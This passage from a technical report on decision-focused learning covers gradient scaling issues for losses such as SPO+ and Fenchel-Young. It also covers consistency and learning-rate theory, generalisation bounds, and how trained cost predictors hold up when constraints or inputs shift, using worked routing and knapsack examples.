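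If the forecasts are (1080, 1060) instead of (10.8, 10.6), noise of ε = 1 is too small to change the decision. Every draw returns B, and the estimated slope of the decision is zero on average. Blackbox differentiation with λ = 1 shifts the costs to (1090, 1071), the solver still returns B, and the gradient is again zero. If the forecasts are tiny, the noise outweighs them and the average decision barely depends on them. In the blackbox method, tiny forecasts make the second solver call return the best decision under the true costs. The gradient then points from the current decision to the best one, as in imitation, and no longer reflects the true cost of mistakes.

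SPO+ has the same two extremes. When the forecasts are much larger than the true costs, its subgradient also becomes the plain difference between the best and the current decision. When they are much smaller, the mixed costs 2ĉ − c are nearly −c, and the solver returns the worst decision under the true costs whatever the forecasts. With forecasts of (0.17, 0.18), for example, the mixed costs are (−9.66, −10.64), so the solver picks B and the subgradient is (2, −2), even though the forecasts already rank the routes correctly. Spitzer and Sanson count this as a failure. It seems milder than the zero gradients of the other methods, because (2, −2) is still a valid subgradient of a convex loss. Following it widens the gap between the forecasts until it is comparable with the true gap, and then the forecasts affect the solver's decision again.

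The Fenchel-Young loss is less vulnerable at large scales. For predicted costs of (1080, 1060), all the noisy runs return B while the target is A, so the gradient is (1, −1), the largest possible. Its drift is in the opposite direction. The average of the noisy runs never exactly equals the target, so training keeps widening the predicted gaps slightly even after the network gets every training route right.

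Spitzer and Sanson propose rescaling the predictions before anything is added to them. One method divides ĉ by its length ‖ĉ‖, which turns (10.8, 10.6) into about (0.71, 0.70). The other divides ĉ by 1 + ‖ĉ‖/κ, which keeps its length below a chosen limit κ and leaves small predictions nearly unchanged; with κ = 100, the forecasts become about (9.4, 9.2). Neither method changes the solver's decision. They tested both on shortest-path and matching problems and report more reliable training. Rescaling is only a partial fix, since no general rule prevents the solver's choice from being very sensitive to the forecasts when two routes have almost the same cost.

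Dividing by the length also removes any remaining information about units. Raw outputs of (10.8, 10.6) and (1080, 1060) both become (0.71, 0.70) and give the same loss, so nothing in training keeps the raw numbers near real travel costs.

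## Theory of when solver-based training should help

The training methods in the previous section all reduce regret, or a stand-in for it, on the training data. Two-stage training does not use regret, but statistical theory shows that it does not always produce worse decisions. Which approach does better depends mainly on whether the model can represent the true relation between features and costs. Except for one set of bounds at the end, the results in this section assume that the test data come from the same distribution as the training data.

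### Why the average cost is enough

Suppose route A always costs 10, while route B costs 8 on half of all days and 16 on the other half, and nothing in the features distinguishes the two kinds of day. B costs 12 on average, so a traveller who wants the lowest expected cost should take A. The rest of B's distribution doesn't matter. The same holds whenever the total cost is linear in the unknown costs, because

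E[c·w | x] = E[c | x]·w.

When the objective is linear, the expected cost of decision w given the features x equals the cost of w under the average costs given x (the conditional mean). Elmachtoub and Grigas base their framework on this equality. For given average costs, day-to-day variation and correlations between roads therefore do not affect which path is best.

The conditional mean also minimises expected squared error. With unlimited data and a model class that contains the conditional mean, two-stage training therefore finds it, and the solver turns it into the best possible decisions. Decision-focused learning may find a different predictor, but it cannot lower the cost further.

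Even these decisions have some regret, because regret compares them with the best choice in hindsight. In the example, route A costs 2 more than B on the half of days when B costs 8, so the average regret of taking A is 1. If a predictor estimates B's cost at 9, the traveller takes B, and the regret is 6 on half of the days, or 3 on average. Liu shows that the gap between a predictor's average regret and the unavoidable minimum always equals the extra cost of its decision under the mean costs, here 12 − 10 = 2. Theoretical papers usually study this gap, called the excess regret.

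Liu also shows that regret is at most the length of the prediction error vector times the distance between the chosen decision and the best one. For the earlier forecasts of (10.8, 10.6) against true costs of (10, 11), the error has length 0.89 and the two routes, written as (1, 0) and (0, 1), are 1.41 apart. The regret therefore can't exceed 1.26, and its actual value is 1.

None of this holds when costs are nonlinear. Suppose a newsagent pays 1 for each paper and loses 4 for each customer who finds none left, and demand is 80 or 120 with equal probability. Ordering the mean demand of 100 costs 140 on average, while ordering 120 costs 120. The best order is the 75th percentile of demand, so even a perfect forecast of the mean leads to the wrong order. Liu describes a similar difficulty when the constraints are uncertain, since a plan that is feasible for the average capacity may be infeasible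 on many days. In such problems the predictor has to predict a statistic other than the mean, and sometimes the whole distribution.

### Conditions under which SPO+ finds the right answer

Most decision-focused methods minimise a surrogate instead of regret, so it matters whether minimising the surrogate also minimises regret. Elmachtoub and Grigas prove that it does for SPO+, a property statisticians call consistency. They assume that the distribution is fully known and that, for given features, the costs have a continuous distribution that is symmetric about its mean, as normally distributed costs do. They also assume that only one decision is optimal under the mean costs.

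The subgradient from the previous section, 2(w(c) − w(2ĉ − c)), shows where the symmetry comes in. If the prediction equals the mean μ, the subgradient is on average

2(E[w(c)] − E[w(2μ − c)]).

The costs 2μ − c are c reflected about its mean μ. If the distribution of c is symmetric, the reflected costs have the same distribution as c, so the two averages cancel and the loss has zero slope. Because the loss is convex, this point is its minimum. The cancellation depends on the factor 2 in the SPO+ formula.

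Skewed costs can break the result. Let A cost 10 as before, and let B cost 9 on 80% of days and 19 on the other 20%, for a mean of 11. A is the better choice. If g is the forecast for B minus the forecast for A, the average SPO+ loss is

0.8·max(0, 1 + 2g) + 0.2·max(0, 9 − 2g).

This is lowest at g = −0.5, where it equals 2, and is 3.8 at the true mean gap of g = 1. So SPO+ sends the traveller down B even with unlimited data and a perfectly flexible model, at an extra cost of 1 per trip, whereas mean squared error leads to the right choice. Spreading the two values of B slightly to make the costs continuous would not change this. Between two routes, SPO+ favours the one that is more often cheaper, and symmetry guarantees that this route also has the lower mean cost. Travel times tend to have a long tail of slow days, so the symmetry condition is a real restriction in routing.

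Heyuan Liu and Paul Grigas (2021), in *Risk Bounds and Calibration for a Smart Predict-then-Optimize Method*, extended the consistency result to models that only come close to minimising the SPO+ loss. They bounded a model's excess regret in terms of its excess SPO+ loss. Combined with a generalisation bound, this implies that training with SPO+ on enough examples leads to low excess regret with high probability.

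Hu, Kallus and Mao (2020), in *Fast Rates for Contextual Linear Optimization*, point out that SPO+ is consistent only if the model class contains the conditional mean, and in that case two-stage training with mean squared error finds the conditional mean too. The consistency theorem therefore implies that SPO+ does no worse than two-stage training in the limit of infinite data, but it gives no reason to prefer SPO+.

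### When the model cannot fit the truth

The case for decision-focused learning rests on misspecification, as in the earlier example of straight lines fitted to curved costs. Suppose a feature x is spread evenly between 0 and 2, and route B costs x³ − 1 more than route A, so that B is better below x = 1. Even with unlimited data, a straight line fitted to this gap by least squares is 3.6x − 2.6, which crosses zero at about 0.72. For x between 0.72 and 1, the traveller takes A although B is cheaper, which adds an average excess regret of about 0.05 per trip. Any rising line that crosses zero at x = 1 has no excess regret, and training on regret would find one.

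As the data grow, minimising regret over a model class generally leads to the predictor in that class that gives the best decisions. Two-stage training instead leads to the one with the smallest prediction error, which may be different. Hu and colleagues think the best-in-class guarantee for regret minimisation may be the main reason to choose decision-focused learning.

The guarantee has two limits. First, the best predictor in a poor class can still be bad. If B were better at both ends of the range and worse in the middle, no straight line could represent the right choices, since a line crosses zero only once. Second, the guarantee applies to minimising regret itself, not a surrogate such as SPO+. The consistency theorem for SPO+ does not cover misspecified models, so the evidence that SPO+ helps with them comes from experiments.

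### When the model is right

Hu and colleagues show that two-stage training can learn much faster than solver-based training when the model is well specified. In their smallest example, the decision w is a number between −1 and 1, and the cost per unit of w is x plus random noise, with x spread evenly between −1 and 1. The best decision is +1 when x is negative and −1 when it is positive. The model predicts a cost of x − θ, and the true θ is 0. If training returns a nonzero θ, the decision is wrong for x between 0 and θ, and the excess regret is θ²/2.

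When the noise has variance 1, two-stage training estimates θ by least squares with a variance of 1/n from n examples, so its average excess regret is 1/(2n), or 0.005 with 100 examples. Minimising the average training cost directly is harder to analyse. Hu and colleagues simulated direct minimisation 500 times for each of many sample sizes between 32 and 2,048. Its excess regret fell roughly as n^(−0.67), compared with n^(−1.02) for two-stage training. At those rates, going from 100 to 10,000 examples would cut excess regret about 100-fold with two-stage training but only about 22-fold with direct minimisation.

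The difference comes from how much of the data each method uses. Least squares uses every example to estimate θ. The average training cost changes only when θ passes one of the recorded x values, so only the examples with x between 0 and θ help to distinguish those two values. There are about nθ/2 of them, and their noise shifts the comparison by an amount of order √(θ/n). The true difference in cost is θ²/2. The noise can therefore hide any θ up to about n^(−1/3), which corresponds to an excess regret of about n^(−2/3), as in the simulation.

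For larger problems, the rates depend on how often two decisions nearly tie. The gap is the difference in mean cost between the best decision and the next-best corner of the feasible set. Hu and colleagues assume that the probability of a nonzero gap smaller than δ shrinks at least as fast as δ^α. With α = 0, this is no restriction. With α = 1, halving δ halves the probability, which is typical for linear costs and smoothly spread features. With a very large α, near-ties hardly ever occur. The table shows how fast excess regret shrinks, omitting logarithmic factors.

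| Near-ties | Two-stage training | Direct regret minimisation |
|---|---|---|
| α = 0 | n^(−1/2) | n^(−1/2) |
| α = 1 | n^(−1) | n^(−2/3) |
| α = 2 | n^(−3/2) | n^(−3/4) |
| any α | n^(−(1+α)/2) | n^(−(1+α)/(2+α)) |

A rough argument explains the two-stage column. Prediction errors are about 1/√n, so they can change the decision only where the gap is smaller than that. This happens with probability about n^(−α/2), and each wrong decision adds about 1/√n of regret. Multiplying the two gives the rate in the table.

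Hu and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can beat the rate in the right-hand column when the only assumption is that the best decision rule is in the class. Two-stage training beats this rate under the stronger assumption that the costs themselves follow the model, which fails under misspecification. The theorems also require a model class that has limited complexity and in which a small average prediction error implies a small error at almost every x. Hu and colleagues show that linear models and decision trees generally meet the second condition.

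The experiments tested the trade-off on a shortest-path problem with 40 roads on a 5-by-5 grid, five features, and mean costs that follow a fifth-degree polynomial. Minimising regret directly was too hard to compute, so they used SPO+ instead, although the theorems do not cover it. Training sets ranged from 50 to 1,000 examples. When the model included the 31 polynomial terms that the true costs need, two-stage training had lower regret than SPO+. With only the five raw features, SPO+ had lower regret, but its regret could still be high. With a flexible kernel method, which can approximate almost any smooth function, two-stage training performed nearly as well as with the correctly specified model, and SPO+ did worse.

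That last result may be the most relevant to neural networks, since it suggests that decision-focused learning has much less of an advantage when the model is flexible. Two-stage training also works with any regression method, including some that do not minimise a loss over a fixed class. Hu and colleagues still favour decision-focused training for shallow trees and other models chosen because they are easy to explain, since such models are bound to be misspecified.

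### Smooth costs and slightly wrong models

When costs are nonlinear, the model has to describe a whole probability distribution. *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation* (Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues, 2023) compares three ways to use the data. Two-stage training fits the distribution by maximum likelihood, which picks the parameters that make the recorded data most probable. The integrated method picks the parameters whose decisions would have cost the least on the recorded data. Sample average approximation uses no model and picks the decision with the lowest average cost on that data.

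If a newsagent loses the same amount on each unsold paper as on each missed customer, the best order is the median demand. Suppose the model of demand is a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 20 and an unknown mean. Maximum likelihood sets the mean to the average of past demand, while the integrated method sets it to the median. If demand is normal, both approach the right order as the sample grows, but the median of a large sample has 1.57 times the variance of the average. Excess regret grows with the square of the error in the order, so it is about 57% higher for the integrated method.

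Elmachtoub and colleagues prove that two-stage training has this kind of advantage for smooth costs in general. When the model is well specified, the excess regret of two-stage training, integrated training and sample average approximation shrinks at the same rate, 1/n, whereas for linear costs the rates differ. But in large samples, two-stage training is the least likely to have excess regret above any given threshold, followed by integrated training and then sample average approximation. Near the optimum, excess regret is the same quadratic function of the parameter error for two-stage and integrated training. Two-stage training fits the parameters by maximum likelihood, which has the smallest possible variance in large samples by the Cramér-Rao bound.

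With a misspecified model, the integrated method does better once there are enough records. If demand is slightly skewed, so that its mean is 2 papers above its median, two-stage training orders 2 papers too many on average, however many records it has, while the integrated method approaches the right quantity. With n records, the average squared error is about 2² + 20²/n for two-stage training and 1.57 × 20²/n for the integrated method, so the two are equal at about 57 records. If the mean is only half a paper above the median, they are equal at about 900 records. With fewer records than this, two-stage training gives better decisions even though its model is wrong.

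The 2023 theorems do not capture this gradual change, because in the limit of unlimited data even a tiny misspecification reverses the order. Two later papers describe it. *Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization* (Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues, 2025) derives comparisons for finite samples. It measures misspecification partly by how much higher the expected cost of two-stage training would be than that of the integrated method, given unlimited data. When this difference is large, the integrated method is much less likely to have a high regret, but when the model is nearly right, very large regrets are rarer with two-stage training.

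*The Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Data-Driven Optimization* (Lan, Liao and colleagues, 2025) assumes that model error shrinks as the sample size n grows, and compares it with sampling noise of order 1/√n. In the table, bias is error from the wrong model and variance is error from limited data.

| Model error compared with noise | Bias | Variance | Lowest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| much smaller | negligible for all | lowest for two-stage | two-stage |
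| about equal | highest for two-stage | lowest for two-stage | depends on the problem |
| much larger | highest for two-stage | negligible for all | sample average, then integrated |

The kind of model error matters as well as its size. Lan and colleagues show that some errors have almost no effect on the decision, including those that resemble a change in the model's own parameters. If the newsagent's demand is 10 papers higher than expected, the mean and the median both rise by 10 and neither method does worse. An error biases the order only if it separates the mean from the median, so a symmetric distribution with heavier tails than the normal does not bias it either.

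A firm that keeps a simple model as its data grow will therefore eventually do better with decision-focused learning, but one that also enlarges its model may never reach that point. This is only a rough guide for neural networks, since the theorems assume a single best setting of the parameters. A neural network has many equivalent settings, because swapping two hidden units leaves its output unchanged.

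### Bounds on regret for new examples

A separate group of results asks how far the average regret on new data can exceed the average regret on the training data. El Balghiti, Elmachtoub and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization Bounds in the Predict-then-Optimize Framework*, give a bound for independent training examples and a feasible set with K corners:

new regret ≤ training regret + 2ω√(2D·log(nK²)/n) + ω√(log(1/η)/(2n)).

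The bound holds with probability at least 1 − η. ω is the largest possible difference in cost between the worst and the best decision. D is the Natarajan dimension, which measures how rich the class of decision rules is. It is roughly the largest number of examples on which the model class can switch between two decisions in every possible combination. For a linear model, D is at most the number of features times the number of costs. K is often very large, but the bound depends only on its logarithm. A 5-by-5 grid of crossings has 70 paths that lead right or down from corner to corner, and a 20-by-20 grid has about 35 billion, but the natural logarithm rises only from about 4 to 24.

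The bound is numerically very loose. For the 5-by-5 grid with 40 roads, five features and 1,000 examples, its middle term is about 5ω, although regret can never exceed ω. Reducing that term to a tenth of ω would take nearly 4 million examples. The bound is useful for showing how the error grows with the size of the problem, but not for predicting the regret of a particular system.

This type of bound also can't settle which training method is better, because it covers every predictor in the class and so applies equally to a model trained on squared error. Elmachtoub and colleagues' bound for nonlinear costs has the same limitation. Its error term shrinks as 1/√n, whereas the actual excess over the best predictor in the class usually shrinks as 1/n.

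El Balghiti and colleagues prove a tighter bound for feasible sets that are strongly convex, meaning that the boundary curves everywhere, like that of a ball. On such a set, a small change in the predicted costs moves the decision only slightly, unless the predictions are close to zero. The bound does not explicitly depend on the number of features or costs, but it replaces the training regret with a stricter version that penalises predictions near zero. It does not apply to shortest paths or other problems whose feasible sets have flat sides.

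### Guarantees for solver-based heuristics

*Learning structured approximations of combinatorial optimization problems* (Parmentier, 2025) gives a guarantee for structured learning with a solver that handles an easier problem than the real one. One example is a scheduling problem where jobs become available at different times and the sum of their completion times must be minimised. This is NP-hard, but if all the jobs were available at the start, the best schedule would put the shortest first. A model therefore gives each job an artificial processing time, and the solver sorts the jobs by it.

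Parmentier trains such systems on problem instances without example solutions, by minimising the average true cost of the schedules that the system produces. This average is piecewise constant in the model's parameters, so it is hard to minimise, and a low average on the training instances does not guarantee a low one on new instances. Parmentier therefore smooths the objective with random perturbations and minimises it with a global search that needs no gradients. This worked well for models with up to about 100 parameters, far fewer than a typical neural network has.

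He proves that, as the number of training instances grows, the average cost of the learned system converges to the lowest that its architecture allows, and he bounds the speed of convergence. A corollary concerns approximation algorithms, which have a proven limit on how far their answers can be from the optimum. An algorithm with a ratio of 2, for instance, never returns a solution that costs more than twice the optimum. If some setting of the parameters makes the learned system reproduce such an algorithm, the trained system keeps the ratio in the limit, on average over the distribution of instances, because training converges to the lowest average cost in the class, which can't be higher than the algorithm's. The original algorithm's guarantee is stronger because it holds for every instance.

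Parmentier applies the corollary to a network design problem in which a planner must connect every site, buying some links now and the rest after uncertain prices become known. The learned system has the same approximation ratio as the best known approximation algorithm, and in his experiments it performs as well as the best heuristic.

### Averages over the training distribution

All these results describe an average over the distribution that produced the training data. El Balghiti and colleagues state this explicitly, and Hu and colleagues also average excess regret over new features. A routing system can have an average normalised regret of 0.3% because it has zero regret on 99% of days and 30% regret on the 1% of days with snow. In a winter with snow on half of the days, the same predictor would have an average regret of about 15%. The bounds do not rule this out, and neither does a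 large training set with the same small share of snowy days. The bounds also assume a fixed feasible set, so they do not cover a new road or a tighter capacity limit.

*Online Decision-Focused Learning* (Capitaine, Haddouche and colleagues, 2025) drops the assumption of a fixed distribution. Features and costs can change from one round to the next, and the system updates its model after each decision. The paper proves bounds on the total extra cost relative to either the best fixed model or the best model for each round. The proofs assume that near-ties are rare, much like those of Hu and colleagues, and that the system receives the true costs at the end of every round. The bounds don't apply to a predictor that stays fixed after training, and a system that does update can still make a few very high-cost decisions if the total stays low.

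## Theory of what carries over when inputs or constraints change

A solver-based loss depends on the predicted costs only through the decisions they lead to in the training problem. A predictor can therefore have a low loss and still be badly wrong about individual costs, and those errors may start to matter when the constraints or inputs change. Published theorems cover parts of this subject, and this report derives the worked examples below and the steps that link the theorems to such changes.

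### Errors that cancel in the training problem

A square block has a two-way road along each side, with a along the top, b on the right, c on the left and d along the bottom. The true costs are a = 1, b = 4, c = 3 and d = 3. Every training trip goes from the top left corner to the bottom right, so the traveller chooses between a + b, which costs 5, and c + d, which costs 6. A predictor that outputs (4, 1, 3, 3) swaps the costs of a and b but still puts the two routes at 5 and 6, so its regret is zero.

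If the roads and their costs stay the same but the trips instead run from the bottom left corner to the top right, the options are d + b, with a true cost of 7, and c + a, with a true cost of 4. The predictor estimates these costs as 4 and 7, so the traveller takes d + b at a cost of 7 instead of 4, a normalised regret of 75%.

More training on the first diagonal would not have helped, because the error, (3, −3, 0, 0), adds up to zero on both training routes. Xu, Mou and colleagues (2026) prove in *Geometric Identification in Predict-Then-Optimize Learning* that an error that adds the same amount to the cost of every feasible decision does not change the SPO+ loss, whatever the true costs are. The other solver-based losses share this property, because the solver's choice depends only on differences in cost between decisions, even when noise is added to the costs. For smoothed problems, Lee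 and colleagues prove as a corollary that their projection removes such an error completely, so the gradient here is zero with or without normal injection. Mean squared error does have a gradient here, which lowers the forecast for a and raises the one for b.

The square has four costs, but only one combination of them, (a + b) − (c + d), affects the training loss. The best route for the new trip depends on (c + a) − (d + b), which can take any value without changing the first combination.

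In a linear model with a separate row of coefficients for each road, solver-based training never changes the forecast of the second combination, (c + a) − (d + b). Every solver-based gradient in this problem is a multiple of (1, 1, −1, −1), so a step of gradient descent moves the forecasts for a and b by the same amount and those for c and d by the opposite amount, and these changes cancel in the second combination. If the weights started at random, the choice on the new diagonal is random too, however long the training lasted. If the engineer first fitted the model with mean squared error, the forecast keeps its fitted value. Optimisers such as Adam, which scale the step for each weight separately, do not change this, because the gradients for the four roads always have the same size. Training a network with shared hidden layers does change the forecast of the second combination, but the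 loss does not push it towards the true value.

### Which costs a new set of constraints requires

Bennouna, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *Data Informativeness in Linear Optimization under Uncertainty*, ask which cost measurements are enough to find the best decision. In one of their examples, a city wants the cheapest route for a subway line but can survey only some of the possible sections. If both ends of the line are in the north, sections far to the south are unlikely to matter. They prove that the measurements, together with what the planner already knows, must cover the differences between all decisions that could turn out to be optimal. If the measurements miss one of these differences and the planner has no prior limits on the costs, the chosen decision can cost arbitrarily more than the best one, however the planner uses the data.

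The theorem is about choosing measurements, but it also suggests a test for whether a predictor will still work when the constraints change. If every difference between decisions in the new problem is a linear combination of differences between decisions in the training problem, a predictor that gets the cost of those training differences exactly right will also make the right choice in the new problem. Otherwise, the new problem depends on costs that the training loss did not constrain.

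On the 5-by-5 grid with 40 roads, 24 independent directions of error in the predicted costs leave the ranking of the training paths unchanged. If the trips switch to the other diagonal and each road costs the same both ways, no combination of differences between paths on one diagonal equals a combination of differences between paths on the other, apart from zero. So 16 of the 24 directions affect the ranking on the new diagonal, and together they can produce any ranking there that road costs can produce. A predictor could therefore have exactly the right cost differences between all the training paths and still rank the new paths wrongly.

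Training on more varied trips reduces the problem. In the square, training on both diagonals covers two combinations of costs. Adding trips between neighbouring corners, where the choice is between one road and the other three, covers all four.

Low regret doesn't mean that the predictor has estimated a cost difference well, even when training covers that difference. Suppose three routes cost 10, 11 and 12, and the forecasts are 5, 9 and 8. The first route correctly has the lowest forecast, and both the regret and the SPO+ loss are zero. If the first route closes, the solver picks the third route, which costs 1 more than the second, even though the remaining choice involves no new differences. Zero regret only required the best route to have the lowest forecast. Other training examples may correct the order of the other two, provided that the first route is sometimes expensive enough for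 their order to matter.

### When SPO+ recovers the true gaps

Variation in the costs can also teach a predictor how large the gaps are, but it doesn't always. Suppose the extra cost of route B over route A is spread evenly between 1 and 2, with a mean of 1.5. The SPO+ loss on a given day is max(0, gap − 2g), where g is the predicted gap. This is zero on every day if g is at least 1, so predictions of 1.5 and 1,000 have the same loss. If a toll then adds 1.7 to the cost of route A, B becomes cheaper by 0.2 on average. With the toll included, a predicted gap of 1.5 gives the right choice, B, while a predicted gap of 3 keeps the traveller on A.

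If the gap is instead spread evenly between −1 and 4, its mean is still 1.5, but B is the better route on a fifth of the days. The average SPO+ loss then has a single minimum, at g = 1.5, so with enough data the predictor would handle the toll correctly.

Xu and colleagues prove when SPO+ has only one solution, the true mean costs, up to errors that cancel. Their result applies to costs that are symmetric about their mean. The solution is unique exactly when, for every error that does not cancel, adding twice that error to each day's true costs makes the original best decision no longer best on at least some days. This condition holds if the costs can fall in any region of values, in the directions that matter for the decision. Training data in which many different decisions are sometimes best should therefore make a predictor easier to reuse. The theorem assumes unlimited data, and Xu and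 colleagues state that it does not guarantee lower regret on a changed problem.

Recorded decisions contain less information than recorded costs. *Pooled Inverse Optimization* (2026) proves that observing the same optimal decision repeatedly narrows the costs down only to a cone, a region that extends in every dimension and contains every positive multiple of each of its points. If a thousand drivers all take route A, we learn that A has a lower cost for them than the other routes, but not how much lower. Training a model on these records with a Fenchel-Young loss would keep widening the predicted gap between A and the other routes. A toll on A would then have no effect on the predicted choice, even if it were large enough to make the drivers switch.

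### The cut-off in a knapsack

Changing the capacity of a knapsack is a milder constraint shift. Suppose five items of equal weight have true values of 10, 8, 6, 4 and 1, and forecast values of 8, 9, 10, 2 and 3. In training, the knapsack holds three items. The forecasts rank the first three items highest, so the choice is right, and the SPO+ loss is also zero. But the forecasts rank those three items in reverse order and swap the last two.

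| Room for | True values of the items chosen | Total | Best total | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 items | 8, 6 | 14 | 18 | 4 |
| 3 items (training) | 10, 8, 6 | 24 | 24 | 0 |
| 4 items | 10, 8, 6, 1 | 25 | 28 | 3 |

The capacity determines the cut-off between chosen and rejected items, and the training loss penalises only mistakes across that cut-off. With 100 items of equal weight and room for 50, each of the 50 best items has to rank above each of the others. If the capacity falls to 30, each of the 30 best has to rank above the other 70, which makes 2,100 comparisons. Training covered 1,500 of these. The other 600 are between items that were both chosen at the original capacity, so their order did not affect the loss.

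When items have different weights, the cut-off is the shadow price of capacity, which rises as the bag shrinks. Suppose an item is worth 3.5 per kilogram but is forecast at 2.5. The error does no harm at a shadow price of 2, but it wrongly excludes the item at a shadow price of 3.

Most of the comparisons carry over, unlike those between the paths on the two diagonals. If every item fits in the bag on its own and the bag may be left empty, any prediction error affects the comparison between at least two feasible choices. We should therefore expect solver-based predictors to perform better under a new capacity than under a new direction of travel, and Lee and colleagues measured much larger losses when the direction changed. The theorem of Bennouna and colleagues extends to binary choices like this one, although determining which differences a problem needs is harder there than in linear problems.

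Two-stage training doesn't depend on a cut-off, since mean squared error penalises an error on any item. If the model can represent the true values, the capacity at test time makes no difference. If it can't, large errors dominate the loss. These often occur on the most valuable items, which may be far from the cut-off at both the old and new capacities. So two-stage training doesn't necessarily do better after a capacity change, even though its loss never involved the old capacity.

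### New inputs when the model can represent the truth

Covariate shift changes only how often each input occurs, so a predictor that is right for a snowy day is still right when snow becomes more common. Whether it gets snowy days right depends on whether the training data contained enough of them.

Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy (2024), in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning*, state the standard result for least squares. Let C be the largest factor by which any input is more common in the test data than in the training data, and let ε be the largest error, over all inputs, of the best model in the class. With n training examples, the average squared error on the test data is at most a constant times

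C·ε² + C·log(N/δ)/n,

where N is the number of models in the class and δ is the probability that the bound fails. If the class contains the true relation, ε is zero and only the second term remains. That term shrinks as the data grow, but C times more slowly than it looks. If snow falls on 1% of training days and on half the days of a bad winter, C is 50, so in the worst case 10,000 training days are worth only 200.

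A similar bound holds for regret. Excess regret, the avoidable part, is never negative for any input, so a predictor's average excess regret on the test data is at most C times its average on the training data. If the training average is zero, so is the test average. This applies to both training methods, so with unlimited data and a well-specified model, covariate shift alone gives no reason to prefer either. The decision-focused predictor may still predict the wrong costs, but these errors can increase regret only if the constraints or prices also change.

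If an input never occurred in training, C is infinite and the bounds give no guarantee. For example, on the first snowy day in a city's records, the forecast depends on how the model extrapolates, whatever the training loss.

### New inputs when the model is misspecified

A misspecified model is wrong for some inputs, and the training data influence which ones. Liu gives an example with two routes, one with a fixed cost and one whose cost depends on a feature x. The best point to switch routes is near x = 1, but the least-squares line puts the switch at x = 4. A line that fits the data worse but crosses the fixed cost near x = 1 gives nearly perfect decisions.

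The two lines lead to different choices only when x is between 1 and 4, so the second line's advantage depends on how many trips fall in that range. If all the new trips have x above 4, the second line has no advantage. If they all lie between 1 and 4, the least-squares line gives the wrong choice on every trip. The second line is never worse, because the best choice switches at only one value of x and the second line switches there too.

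Liu also recommends collecting data mainly between 0 and 2, where it can change a decision. That is efficient for this problem, but it would be a poor choice if the price of the fixed route later fell and the best switching point moved to x = 6.

The ranking of the two methods can reverse when there is more than one switching point. Suppose route B goes through a tunnel that floods in the rain. It costs 1 less than route A on dry days, 1 more on rainy days and 3 less on snowy days. The model is a straight line in a weather code of 0 for dry, 1 for rain and 2 for snow, so it can't represent two switches. In training, 50% of days are dry, 40% rainy and 10% snowy.

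The least-squares line for the cost of B minus the cost of A is 0.09x − 0.45, which is negative for all three weather codes. The two-stage model therefore always chooses B, which is wrong only in the rain. Minimising regret gives a line that crosses zero between dry and rain, so the model chooses correctly in the rain but wrongly in the snow. This model has lower regret on the training days because snow is rare.

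| Dry, rainy and snowy days | Excess regret per trip, two-stage | Excess regret per trip, decision-focused |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, 40%, 10% (training) | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 50%, 50%, 0% | 0.5 | 0 |
| 50%, 10%, 40% | 0.1 | 1.2 |

More rain increases the advantage of decision-focused learning, and more snow turns it into a large disadvantage. A model with a separate number for each type of weather would be right on all three, so the mix of weather would no longer matter.

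Least squares has a similar weakness even with unlimited data. In an example by Amortila and colleagues, the model class contains just two predictors. One is off by 0.1 on every input. The other is exactly right on 96% of training inputs and off by slightly less than 0.5 on the remaining 4%. The first has an average squared error of 0.01 and the second slightly less, so least squares picks the second. If the test inputs all come from the 4%, its squared error is almost 25 times the first predictor's. The paper proves that this can happen for any C and ε with √C·ε at most 1/2, and it proposes a regression method that avoids the problem without knowing the test distribution.

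The theorem is about squared error, but the same construction works for regret. Suppose one predictor has an excess regret of 0.1 on every trip, and another has 2.4 on 4% of trips and none on the rest. The second has the lower average, 0.096, so minimising regret selects it, but its excess regret rises to 2.4 per trip if those 4% become the whole workload. There is therefore no general theoretical answer to which method degrades more under covariate shift when the model is misspecified. It depends on whether the new inputs fall where one method makes its errors or where the other does.

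### Measuring a shift by its effect on decisions

Statisticians usually measure a shift by how far the distribution has moved. The Wasserstein distance, for example, is the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn the old distribution into the new one. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) shows that the extra loss from ordinary training after a shift is at most proportional to this distance, plus terms that don't depend on it. It also gives an example in which the extra loss grows in proportion to the distance, so the bound cannot be improved in general.

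For a particular optimisation problem, the bound can be far too pessimistic. If every cost doubles, the distribution shifts a lot but no decision changes. A small shift can change many decisions, but it can't make the old ones much more expensive than the new best ones. If A costs 10 and B costs 10.01 on every trip, raising A's cost by 0.02 makes B the best choice on every trip, but staying on A costs only 0.01 more than switching. *Decision-Focused Optimal Transport* applies Liu's bound on regret to such cases, with the change in costs in place of the prediction error.

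The paper replaces the Wasserstein distance with a decision-focused divergence. It pairs members of the old population with members of the new one, keeps the old decision for each pair, and averages the regret. The divergence is the lowest average over all pairings. Apart from ties, it is zero exactly when each decision is optimal for the same share of both populations.

This measure is also easier to estimate. The paper's bound on the estimation error falls as 1/√n with n samples, whatever the number of costs, so four times as much data halves the bound. For the squared Wasserstein distance, the standard bound falls as n^(−2/d) with d costs when d is above 4. For the small grid, which has 40 roads, halving that bound takes about a million times as much data.

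A low divergence does not show that a cost predictor still works, because the divergence pairs old and new trips without regard to their features. Suppose route A is 2 cheaper than route B on morning trips, B is 2 cheaper than A on evening trips, and there are equally many of each. Then a new one-way system reverses the pattern. Each route is still best for half the trips, so the divergence is zero, but a predictor that relies on the time of day now loses 2 on every trip. Pairing old and new trips at random would give a regret of 1, but the regret would also be 1 if nothing had changed, so this doesn't detect the shift either. The direct test is to estimate the regret of the predictor's decisions on current inputs under current costs, much as Zheng and colleagues do for a fixed plan.

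Like regret, a decision-focused distance applies to one set of constraints. If the true costs of the square block changed from (1, 4, 3, 3) to (4, 1, 3, 3), the divergence would be zero for trips on the first diagonal and 3 for trips on the second. The same is true of nonlinear problems. Liu describes three types of customer whose demand distributions have different shapes but the same 70th percentile, 10 units. If the prices make the 70th percentile the best order, a shop should order 10 units for each type and doesn't need to tell them apart. If the wholesale price falls and the best order becomes the 90th percentile, the three types may need different orders, and a model that treated them as the same would have to learn the difference from new data.

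## Benchmark tests on data like the training data

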